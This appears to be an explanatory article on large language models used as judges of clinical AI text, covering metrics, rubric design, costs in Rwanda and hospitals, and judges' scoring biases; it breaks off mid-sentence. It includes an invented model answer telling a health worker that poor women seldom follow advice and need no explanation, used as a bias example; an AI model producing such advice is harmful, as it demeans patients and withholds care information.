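# Language Models as Judges of Clinical AI Output, and the Bias They Miss

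## What an LLM judge does and what bias means here

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large collections of text to write replies to text. Hospitals and health services are trying LLMs on writing that clinicians used to do themselves, such as answering a health worker's question about a patient, summarizing a long record, or turning a specialist's findings into a letter the patient can follow. All of this is clinical output, meaning text that an AI system writes for care. Someone has to check this output, but there is more of it than clinicians can read.

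An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text from another model or from a person. It receives the text and a rubric, a written list of criteria with their scales, and returns scores, often with a line or two of explanation. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a healthcare review, describes the use of these judges on record summaries, answers to medical questions and transcripts of online psychotherapy.

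The practice comes from testing general-purpose chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named it and were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Medical researchers adopted the practice quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 7 healthcare studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

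### Why counting shared words falls short

The older way to grade generated text automatically is to compare it with a human-written reference text. The most common measure is ROUGE, which counts the words or short word sequences that the two texts share. The ROUGE-L variant finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts and expresses its length as a fraction of the text. In the review *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), 74 of 113 studies used some form of ROUGE.

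*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by changing the 3 to an 8 in the radiology phrase "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" (the lingula is part of the left lung). Six of the seven words remain in order, so the share of the reference recovered is 6/7, or 0.86, although an 8-cm mass may need quite different treatment. The paper also rewords "No interval change in pleural effusion" as "Pleural effusion is essentially unchanged". The meaning is the same, but only two of the six reference words remain, which gives 0.33.

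Li and colleagues built 400 such pairs, half with a clinically dangerous error and half with a harmless change, and had clinicians check them. ROUGE-L averaged 87.9 out of 100 on the dangerous half and 66.0 on the harmless half. Some of the gap exists because the team deliberately left more unaltered text around the dangerous errors. But a real report with one wrong number looks much like this, and a usable measure would have scored the harmless half higher.

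The reference text is also a problem, because it can contain information the model was never given. Researchers often treat the discharge summary a physician writes when a patient leaves hospital as the correct answer for a model to match. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break the physicians' summaries of 200 admissions into 33,522 separate facts, then searched the earlier notes for each one and found support for only 18.8%. The rest may well be correct, because a physician adds decisions made on the day, things the patient said, and conclusions that nobody had yet written down. But a model working from the earlier notes could reproduce every supported fact and still recover less than a fifth of the reference. A low overlap score therefore doesn't show whether the model left something out or never had the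 information. Some tasks have no ideal reference at all, as *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (2026) reports for summaries of patient records.

Clinicians can prefer notes that score lower on word overlap. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared model-written and physician-written notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, the model's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' notes 0.088. Three emergency physicians then read both notes for 50 patients and rated the physicians' notes higher for usefulness (4.36 out of 5, against 4.04 for the model's) and safety (4.50 against 4.06). The model had an advantage on overlap because the team had trained it on notes edited in the same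 way as the reference notes. Genovese and colleagues describe two note-writing systems that had nearly identical automatic scores, although human readers found that one contradicted itself far more often about the patient's age, gender or body parts.

Overlap measures have some value. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on cone-beam CT scans, ROUGE-L and a similar measure, BLEU, correlated moderately with clinicians' rankings (0.53 to 0.56 in absolute value). The study still used expert scoring for safety and correctness.

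Clinician review became the standard because clinicians can notice a missing diagnosis, or advice that would hurt a particular patient, without a reference text. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that most rubrics for this review derive from instruments for grading doctors' own notes. One of these instruments, the PDQI-9, has nine questions about the quality of a physician's note. Newer versions also cover faults that matter more in machine-written text, such as invented facts. As with any expert marking, reviewers need training, their backgrounds influence their scores, and they have little time. An LLM judge scores the text in the clinician's place, using the same rubric.

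### One judging call

Community health workers in Rwanda are the first people many patients turn to. They have limited formal training and follow a fixed national decision algorithm (Menon and colleagues, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, 2025). To study how well language models could advise these workers, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 2026) trained 101 of them to present a case in a standard order: the patient's situation, the background, the worker's own assessment, the action taken or recommended, and the question.

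Here is an invented case in that form. A woman of 24, seven months pregnant, has had fever and a headache for two days. She lives with two small children in a poor household, two hours' walk from the health centre. The health worker suspects malaria and has told her to rest and drink. Should she go to the health centre today, or can she wait? A language model replies:

> Send her to the health centre today, because fever in pregnancy can endanger mother and baby. Ask a relative to walk with her. Women from poor families seldom follow advice, so do not spend time explaining why.

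A program sends the judge the question, the answer and everything it needs for grading. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) use a rubric with eleven criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Some concern medical substance, such as agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Others cover how clear the answer is, whether it suits local conditions in Rwanda, and how far it avoids bias based on age, gender, ethnicity or income. The judge receives instructions not to let length or phrasing affect the scores, along with four worked examples showing scores that people gave. It must return a single structured record containing the eleven scores and a brief justification.

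A good judge might give the invented answer 5 for understanding the question and 5 for agreement with medical consensus. It might give 4 for omissions, because the answer names no warning signs to watch for on the walk, and 2 for demographic bias, where 5 means no bias. The justification could read: "Prompt referral is right. The answer omits warning signs. The last sentence stereotypes poor women and tells the worker to withhold an explanation."

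A worse judge might return the same scores except for a 5 on demographic bias, with a justification that praises the clear referral. The two judges' averages over the eleven criteria would differ by only 3/11, or about 0.27 of a point, so anyone who looked only at the average would hardly notice. The justification helps here, and Zheng and colleagues counted explanations among the method's main advantages, because a person can check them against the answer. But explanations are also generated text, and a fluent one can accompany a wrong score.

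### The three judging formats

The call just described is pointwise, meaning that the judge reads one text and gives it one score per criterion. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on texts from a German university hospital. They compared the pointwise format with two others and listed what goes wrong when each fails.

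| Format | What the judge does | Clinical example | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Scores one text on a criterion | How concise is this radiology summary, from 1 to 5? | A hospital adopts a poor model on the strength of inflated scores, or rejects a good one |
| Pairwise | Chooses between two texts, sometimes with a tie allowed | Which of these two discharge summaries for the same patient is better organised? | The weaker model wins the comparison |
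| Pass-or-fail | Says whether a defined fault is present | Does this section of a patient letter contain an error? | Harmful text gets through, or false alarms wear away clinicians' trust |

Pairwise judging brings out small differences, but comparing n systems on one question takes n(n−1)/2 calls, which is 45 for ten systems and 190 for twenty. Repeating every comparison with the order reversed doubles the number of calls. Pointwise judging needs only one call per text, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pass-or-fail judging is closest to a safety check in a working clinic, which decides whether each text goes out.

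A judge that does well in one format may do badly in another. Pakull and colleagues found judges that agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other in one format, but not in another. Each format in their audit used its own set of texts, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a hospital that has seen a judge do well at pointwise scoring has no evidence yet that the same judge can stop a harmful letter.

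### Three things that "bias" can mean

Writers on this subject use one word for three separate faults.

Biased content is wording or advice in a single output that stereotypes, demeans or wrongly disadvantages a group. The last sentence of the invented answer is an example because it insults poor women and advises the health worker to explain less to them. A reader who recognises this kind of bias can identify it from the answer alone.

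Unequal treatment is a difference in outputs between patients who differ only in a trait that should not matter clinically. Suppose the model receives the health worker's question twice, with only the woman's marital status changed. It recommends that the married woman go to the health centre today and that the unmarried woman wait to see how she feels tomorrow. Both replies may be courteous. A judge that reads only the reply about the unmarried woman might mark it down as unsafe, but cannot tell that she was treated unequally without comparing the two replies.

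Scoring bias is a judge's tendency to reward something other than quality, such as length or AI authorship. It can occur even when the patient's age, sex and income play no part. If someone pads the invented answer with three more sentences that repeat the referral advice, and its score goes up, the judge has a scoring bias. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, adding reworded copies of list items to 23 chatbot answers. Two of their three judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Newer judges also show scoring bias. In the German audit, reversing the order of two discharge summaries changed between 17% and 34% of a judge's choices, depending on the model, and all six judges switched towards the model-written summary more often than towards the human one.

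A judge can fail on any one of these and do well on the others. Williams and colleagues found that two of their five judges, GPT-5 and MedGemma, favoured long answers no more than clinicians did, but both gave almost every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, although Rwandan clinicians had marked some down. Pakull and colleagues tested six models, most of which matched the experts more than 92% of the time on whether nursing notes and their summaries contained stigmatising language, although that figure does not measure how many of the stigmatising texts the judges caught. But the same six models were swayed by the order of two texts and by who had written them. A judge with neither weakness would still miss unequal treatment if it saw only one patient's answer at a time.

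## What judging costs, and why under-resourced hospitals want it automated

Hospitals consider LLM judges despite these faults because clinicians' time is expensive. In a study in Rwanda, Williams and colleagues paid clinicians 13,325 francs, about $9.17, for each response they rated. The most expensive of their five LLM judges, Anthropic's Claude-4.1-Opus, cost an average of $0.118 per response in English and $0.122 in Kinyarwanda, the language most Rwandans speak. A clinician's rating therefore cost about 75 times as much as the judge's.

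Suppose a hospital's AI tools produce 10,000 answers, summaries and letters a month. At the Rwandan fee, having a clinician rate each one costs $91,700 a month, or $1.1 million a year. A language model judge costs $1,220 a month, or less than $15,000 a year. In the Rwandan study, two clinicians scored every response. A hospital that did the same and paid both the full fee would spend $2.2 million a year.

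Physicians' time matters as much as the money. According to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), a press release from the University of Wisconsin's health system, a physician took about 10 minutes to check one AI-written summary of a patient's record. Genovese and colleagues report that the university's AI judge took 22 seconds. At those rates, checking 10,000 summaries would take 1,667 physician hours, or about a month of full-time work for ten physicians. The judge would need 61 hours of computing, which can run overnight.

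In poorer countries, the physicians may not be available to hire. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared about 3,000 answers to Kenyan nurses' questions. Six family physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated them in pairs over nearly four weeks. At that pace, rating 10,000 outputs a month would take about 17 such physicians.

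The 75-fold gap depends on local pay. Physicians in rich countries cost more than $9.17 per rating, so the gap there is probably wider. In Rwanda it may be narrower, because research fees tend to exceed ordinary wages. When Rutunda and colleagues estimated the cost of checking a national advice service, they assumed physicians would be paid only a tenth of the rating fee, about $0.92, which is still 7.5 times the cost of the judge. At that rate, physician review would cost more than $13 million a year if 60,000 community health workers each asked one question every working day.

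Checking the same service's 15 million answers a year with a judge that costs $0.122 per answer would cost about $1.8 million, assuming 250 working days. Writing those answers would cost only about $66,000 at the average price Rutunda and colleagues measured for Kinyarwanda, $0.0044 per answer. Because grading every answer with the most expensive judge would cost 28 times as much as producing the answers, a health ministry would probably have to use a cheaper judge or grade only a sample.

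Language also affects the price. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and models break Kinyarwanda into more pieces than English. Rutunda and colleagues counted an average of 1,173 tokens per answer in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, although the word counts were similar. All five judges in the Rwandan study cost 3.6% to 11.2% more to run in Kinyarwanda.

### What one hospital's assistant produces

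The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an AI assistant into its electronic record system. Staff use it mostly to find facts in a patient's record, summarize the record and draft notes. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 physicians and then the first five months of use across the hospital. In those five months, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations and sent 20,225 messages.

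That is just under 4,000 messages a month from one tool at one hospital. If checking each reply takes 10 minutes, as it did for the Wisconsin summaries, checking them all would take four physicians working full time.

The hospital relied on clinicians to report problems. They could rate any reply, pick a reason from a list and add a comment. During the pilot they rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. After the wider launch they left 190 ratings in five months, less than 1% of replies. Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew that someone was watching. On a busy ward, rating a reply takes time away from looking after patients, and clinicians could carry on working without doing it.

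The ratings were also a poor sample of the replies. In the pilot, 13 of the 18 written comments accompanied negative votes, so a reply that drew no comment could have been good enough or had a fault nobody noticed. The clinicians complained of missing pathology reports, an omitted family doctor and an answer in Spanish. No comment concerned stereotyping or unfair treatment, but with so few ratings, this is weak evidence that such faults didn't occur. Griot and colleagues conclude that a hospital may need to sample conversations systematically or have a second model look for unsafe replies. The second option is a task for an LLM judge.

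### A free judge from Wisconsin

Until recently, a hospital that wanted a judge had to build one. The Wisconsin team spent about a year building theirs, and seven physicians answered more than 8,000 questions about summary quality to establish that its scorecard was reliable. On 25 November 2026, UW Health announced that any health system could use the judge for free. The code is in a public repository run by Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, but a hospital does not need to be an Epic customer to use it. The judge scores a summary on nine items, including accuracy, completeness and freedom from stigmatising language, and flags poor summaries but does not correct them. UW Health uses it on record summaries and AI-drafted clinic notes.

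Epic's *Evaluation-Instruments* repository supplies the rubric, the instructions for the judge and the code that collects the scores. A small hospital would still have to arrange and pay for access to a language model, install the Python package, and prepare a file for each case with the summary, the notes behind it and the specialty of the clinician who will read it. A large hospital has staff who can do this in a few days, but a hospital with 20 beds may have nobody who can.

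The repository's instructions also advise users to review an instrument before applying it to a task its developers did not calibrate it for. A Rwandan health worker's question is very different from a Wisconsin record summary. In teaching slides in *Clinical Practice Enhanced by AI Grand Rounds*, Liao and Chen (2026), a UW Health director and a University of Wisconsin statistician, list data shift among the common pitfalls of evaluation. Data shift means that the texts in use differ from those used to test the method.

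England's health service offers another free toolkit, *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026), which combines a guide to choosing an evaluation method with automatic tests of that method on deliberately altered data. For example, a hospital can insert a known error into a good note and check whether the judge's score falls, without paying a clinician to label the note. This tests the judge only on the kinds of error that someone thought to insert.

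### Which hospitals test their AI tools

US surveys show a large gap in local testing, but they cover predictive AI, which estimates risks such as readmission, rather than tools that write text. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had tested on their own patients' data. For hospitals that used such models, the table gives the percentage that had tested most or all of them. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly far from other hospitals.

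| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |

In one year, the gap in bias testing between independent hospitals and hospitals in health systems grew from 16 to 31 percentage points, because only the hospitals in systems improved. The figures for independent hospitals are less certain, since only 37% of them used predictive AI. All the data is self-reported, and about half of the hospitals did not reply.

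Other analyses look directly at hospitals' finances, which independence alone doesn't indicate. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes research led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota on 2,425 hospitals in the 2023 survey. Among those using predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to do both, Healthcare Dive reported. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, reports that hospitals in deprived areas did less testing than well-resourced systems. Nong points out that poorer hospitals tend to buy their tools off the shelf, so their patients may differ most from the people the developer designed them for.

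Local testing can show that a product performs worse than claimed. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the example of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In outside researchers' tests, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, far below the advertised figure.

Generative AI has meanwhile spread quickly, including to hospitals that do little testing. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had it built into their record systems (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). A year later the share was 61%, and 77% used generative AI in some form (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About a third of hospitals used it to write discharge summaries for patients. After adjustment for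 other characteristics, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was small and not statistically significant.

Everson and colleagues also compared the use of generative AI with the testing of predictive AI. Their figures imply that, among hospitals already using both in 2024, nearly a quarter did not check most of their predictive models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch. Generated text is harder to check in one respect, because a hospital can compare a readmission forecast with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read a letter to judge its quality. A hospital without the staff to test its predictive models is unlikely to have the staff to review generated text.

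Hospitals also face growing outside pressure to test their AI. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI that covers bias reduction and safety monitoring (HIT Consultant, 2026). A free judge is an obvious choice for a hospital that wants the certificate and has no evaluation staff.

### What the price per call leaves out

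Before a hospital can rely on the judge, someone has to check it against reference labels from clinicians. If two clinicians each rate 500 outputs at the Rwandan fee, the labels cost $9,170, more than running the judge for seven months. The hospital may have to buy new labels when it changes the judge model or starts using AI for a different kind of text.

Work in a local language needs linguists too. Rutunda and colleagues paid linguists about $1.13 per health worker's question to correct the automatic transcript against the recording, and supervisors then rechecked a tenth of the transcripts. Nurses received about $0.48 per question to screen out unusable ones and sort the rest by topic.

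Computing is cheap only if the hospital is allowed to send patient records to an outside company. Williams and colleagues used outside companies' services to run four of their five judges. Saint-Luc keeps patient data inside its own network and spent $400,000 on a server, which it also uses for other work. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run smaller models on equipment costing less than $50,000. Spread over three years, $50,000 is about $1,400 a month, slightly more than the most expensive judge's fees for 10,000 outputs.

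Reviewing flagged outputs also costs money, because a flag is useful only if somebody reads the output and decides what to do about it. The table below shows the costs for the same hospital, with 10,000 outputs a month, if the judge flags 5% of them, one clinician reads each flagged output, and the hospital renews its 500 labels once a year. The prices come from the two Rwandan studies, but the 5% and the 500 are invented.

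| Item | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10,000 × $0.122 | $1,220 |
| Clinician labels | 500 × 2 × $9.17, over 12 months | $764 |
| Linguists | 500 × $1.13, over 12 months | $47 |
| Reading flagged outputs | 500 × $9.17 | $4,585 |
| Total | | $6,616 |

The total, which excludes equipment and staff to run the software, is more than five times the judge's fees but only a fourteenth of what it would cost to have clinicians read everything. Most of it depends on the share of outputs flagged, so a judge that raises many false alarms soon becomes expensive. Low follow-up costs can also mean that a judge is missing problems. The judges in the Rwandan study raised hardly any bias flags, so following them up would have cost very little, but the hospital would have learned nothing about bias.

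### Whether an imperfect judge beats no evaluation

The argument for using a judge anyway is that a poor hospital has no panel of physicians for it to replace. Without a judge, the hospital would have either nothing or something like Saint-Luc's voluntary ratings, which covered fewer than one reply in a hundred. Going by the American figures, it is likely to use the AI tool with or without a judge. If the judge catches some dangerous omissions that nobody would otherwise have seen, patients are better off, even if it misses others. Williams and colleagues, who are cautious about judges, allow that a jury of several judges might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models.

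The main objection is that a hospital may act on a good score. If 10,000 outputs get full marks for avoiding bias, managers can reasonably believe they have tested for it, and may record the check as done and stop looking. A hospital that had run no test would at least know that it hadn't checked for bias. That mistake would harm patients, and the hospitals most likely to rely on a judge alone often serve the poorest patients. Williams and colleagues warn that using judges in their current state risks perpetuating health inequities, and they call it premature to phase out human raters.

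Both arguments can be right, because they concern different faults. According to Pakull and colleagues, the validity of a decision based on a judge's scores depends on whether the judge agrees with experts under the conditions in which people will use it. If a judge has been shown to catch a type of error in similar texts, using it is better than having no judge, even if it is imperfect. For biased content in answers to Rwandan health workers, the evidence suggests that it is not, and a hospital could spend the same money better.

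The $1,220 that pays for a month of judging could instead pay for 133 ratings by a local clinician. If 2% of the 10,000 outputs contained biased content that a clinician would recognise, a judge that gave every output full marks would miss all 200 of them. A random sample of 133 outputs would include two or three of them on average and have a 93% chance of including at least one.

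## Writing the rubric and choosing the judge

A hospital that builds its own judge has to start with the rubric. It can use the same few general criteria for every output, or ask clinicians to write separate criteria for each case. HealthBench and MedHELM, two large tests of medical AI, use opposite approaches.

### General criteria or criteria for each case

In 2025, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. The model under test writes the next reply in each. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part. They wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or not met. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if it describes something the reply should avoid. The score is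 the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

For the invented answer about the pregnant woman with fever, a physician might write three criteria: the answer sends her to the health centre today (10 points), names warning signs to watch for on the walk (5 points), or says that rest at home is enough (−8 points). The answer meets only the first, so it scores 10 out of 15, or 0.67. The answer also insults poor women, but this doesn't lower its score because the physician didn't foresee an insult.

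MedHELM uses general criteria. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 37 tests based on clinical work, 13 of which called for free text. A jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 scored each free-text answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the answer's final score was the average of the jury's nine ratings. The preprint, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), gives the jury's instructions for clinical notes. Each criterion is a single question, such as whether the note includes all the important medical details from the conversation. The instructions label only the ends of the scale, "very poor" and "excellent", and leave the difference between a 3 and a 4 to each juror.

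A hospital with 10,000 outputs a month can't ask physicians to write criteria for each one, but it can apply one page of general criteria to all of them. Such criteria may not separate good texts from bad, however. The three MedHELM jurors gave average clarity scores of 4.74 to 4.97, so a third of the final score hardly varied. Bedi and colleagues suggest that criteria written for each case could work better, especially where no ideal answer exists. They also note that HealthBench's criteria reward exhaustive, cautious replies, which a busy clinician may not want. A hospital could use detailed, case-specific criteria on a few hundred fixed test cases when it chooses a model, and general criteria for monthly checks.

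| | HealthBench | MedHELM |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Yes-or-no criteria for each conversation | Accuracy, completeness and clarity, from 1 to 5 |
| Judge | GPT-4.1 | Jury of three models |
| Measure of agreement | Macro F1 | Intraclass correlation |
| Judge with clinicians | 0.572 to 0.706 | 0.47 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.569 to 0.730 | 0.43 |
| Detection of biased content | Not tested | Separate test, outside the jury's rubric |

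The two measures are not comparable, although 1 means perfect agreement on both. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between texts rather than disagreement between raters. Bedi and colleagues first put every rater's scores on a common scale, so scoring every text one point too high would not lower a jury's result.

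In both tests, the judge agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The evidence for MedHELM is thin, however, because it comes from 56 texts and the jury's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the 31 clinical notes, the jury scored 0.31, below both the clinicians (0.46) and the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L (0.45). On the 25 answers to patients' questions, it scored 0.63, above the clinicians' 0.52. The comparison also favoured the jury, since Bedi and colleagues compared it with the average of several clinicians, which is steadier than the single colleague's ratings they compared each clinician with.

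Neither system shows whether its judge notices biased content while grading. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, only MedHELM assessed demographic bias. In its RaceBias test, a model reads 167 answers to medical questions and says whether each contains harmful, inaccurate or race-based content. MedHELM also ran this test on the models that served as its jurors. GPT-4o classified 90% of the answers correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and Llama 3.3 57%. A model could get some of these right by spotting a medical error without recognising racism. When these models served as jurors, their rubric had no criterion for reporting bias.

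### Turning one vague item into several checks

The Rwandan rubric does have such a criterion, scored from 1 to 5. A 4 could mean that the judge found one mildly patronising phrase or nothing in particular. Replacing the item with several yes-or-no questions, and requiring the judge to quote the text that supports each yes, makes the judgment easier to check. The table applies five such questions to the invented answer.

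| Check | Verdict on the invented answer |
|---|---|
| Does the answer make a claim about how a social group behaves? | Yes: "Women from poor families seldom follow advice" |
| Does it tell the worker to give the patient less information, time or choice because of who she is? | Yes: "do not spend time explaining why" |
| Does it change the urgency, tests or treatment because of a social trait, without a medical reason? | No |
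| Does it assume facts about the patient that the question doesn't state? | No |
| Does it use a demeaning word for her or her group? | No |

With these checks, the judge flags biased content that previously changed an average score by only a fraction of a point. A program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the answer, and a clinician who disagrees can say which verdict is wrong. The hospital can also measure how well the judge does on each check, and may find that it catches demeaning words but misses advice to explain less.

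MedHELM's format puts the judge's score before its explanation. Because a language model writes its text in sequence, the explanation cannot influence the score. For a bias check, it makes more sense to have the judge quote the relevant words before giving its verdict.

Using several checks produces more false alarms. If each of five checks wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, and the mistakes fall on different outputs, together they flag about 5%. At the hospital with 10,000 outputs a month, a clinician would have to read nearly 500 sound outputs that had been wrongly flagged. The checks are also harder to test when faults are rare. If 2% of outputs are biased, a set of 500 labelled outputs contains about ten biased ones, or an average of two per check, which is too few to tell a good check from a bad one.

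A list also covers only the kinds of bias its writers thought of. Local readers may recognise an insult that fits none of the five questions, so the rubric should keep an open-ended question about anything else the patient could find unfair. Yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a clumsy phrase from a dangerous one, but the judge could add a severity rating for just the flagged outputs. The third check works only if the AI's answer reveals its reason. Otherwise, unequal treatment shows up only when that answer is compared with one given to a second patient.

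More precise instructions can bring a judge's scores closer to clinicians'. Genovese and colleagues describe a team that refined a GPT-4o judge on 94 sets of medical questions and answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error was 1.20 with the original instructions, 0.94 with worked examples and 0.62 with scoring guidelines. But in the German audit, written rules for each criterion made all six judges' pointwise scores less accurate.

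### Judges that respond to the form of the rubric

Careful wording in a rubric is useful only if the judge applies it to the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with HealthBench's criteria and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers. It did better than chance and in some settings scored above 0.8 on standard measures.

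This result has an innocent explanation, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Almost any medical answer mentions seeing a doctor, so a classifier can guess that a criterion about seeing a doctor will usually get a yes. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more tests in which the verdict ought to change:

- They kept the conversation and the criterion the same and gave the judge two answers, one written to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.
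- They kept the answer the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by LLaMA.

In the second test, the judge often gave the same verdict whether the criterion called for a piece of advice or forbade it. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some pairs may have been faulty, though the researchers did manual checks. The results also come from a single judge with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). That judge is far weaker than the models most hospitals would use, so the results don't show that GPT-4.1 makes the same mistakes on HealthBench.

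A hospital can run these tests on its own judge. If the hospital deletes the last sentence of the invented answer, the verdicts on the first two checks should change from yes to no. If it keeps the sentence but asks the judge whether the answer is free of claims about how a group behaves, the verdict on that check should change too. Two hundred such calls would cost about $24 with the most expensive judge in the Rwandan study.

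### Choosing the model

Many evaluators use a judge from the same family as the model it grades. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 27 of their 49 studies relied entirely on OpenAI's GPT models as judges. They warn that two models from one family share training data and therefore share gaps in knowledge. If the model that writes patient letters has learned an outdated dose, a judge from the same family may miss the error.

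Apart from sharing the writing model's gaps, a judge might favour output from related models, though the clinical evidence for this is weaker. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had three models grade more than 3,000 AI-written diagnoses for South African hospital cases. None favoured diagnoses from its own model or company. In the German audit, one judge had written the discharge summaries it compared, but other judges favoured those summaries more than it did. Pakull and colleagues attributed this to a general preference for the style of machine-written text. A judge from another model family is still the better choice because it may have knowledge the writing model lacks, but it may not be neutral between human and machine prose.

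Where the judge runs depends partly on privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health information in a special category that organisations may use only on listed grounds. A hospital that sends records to an outside company remains responsible for them and must bind the company by contract, and it needs further safeguards if the data leaves the EU. The law doesn't ban commercial models, but running the judge inside the hospital avoids most of these problems. This requires an open-weight model, whose published parameters let others run it on their own machines. Pakull and colleagues tested only open-weight models for this reason. In the United States, Bedi and colleagues could use commercial models because they ran them on a computing system that met US health privacy rules.

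A local copy also stays the same until the hospital replaces it, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted model and leave the hospital with reference labels for a judge it no longer has. But a hospital's own hardware limits the size of the model. Pakull and colleagues had to compress their larger judges to make them fit. Bedi and colleagues tested three small open models, of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, on RaceBias and found that they were right on only 14%, 50% and 59% of the answers. A hospital that chooses such a model for privacy may get a judge that recognises very little racial bias.

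In Li, Akhtar and colleagues' review, 43 of the 49 studies used general-purpose judges, and the available comparisons give little reason to prefer medical ones. MedGemma, the only medical model in the German audit, caught as few as 13% of the harmful errors in patient letters, while the best general model caught 90%. Its judgments were also the most affected by the order of two texts. But MedGemma is only one model, and it was smaller than most of the others, so these results can't establish whether medical training helps. In a study that Dennstädt describes in *Medicine*, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also answered medical questions better than two specialised tools that many doctors use.

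Models that reason at length before answering are not always better judges. Pakull and colleagues compared two versions of the same large Qwen model on the patient letters. Given the same instructions, the ordinary version caught 90% of the harmful errors and the reasoning version caught 62%, though the reasoning version raised fewer false alarms. The ordinary version would be the better choice for a safety check in which clinicians review what the judge flags, if they have time to read the extra false alarms.

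### How a jury combines its scores

A hospital can use a jury instead of a single judge. According to Li and colleagues, who reviewed 134 healthcare studies, a jury can consist of different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model with several versions of the instructions. Juries usually combine yes-or-no answers by majority vote and numerical scores by averaging.

With equal weights, the score of a three-member jury is (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3, where each s is one juror's score. The alternative is to fit the weights to clinicians' ratings. A program finds the weights, adding up to 1, that bring the jury's score, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, closest to the clinicians' scores on a set of labelled texts. "Closest" can mean the smallest sum of squared differences or of absolute differences. A 4-point difference counts as much as sixteen 1-point differences under the squared rule, but only as much as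 four under the absolute rule.

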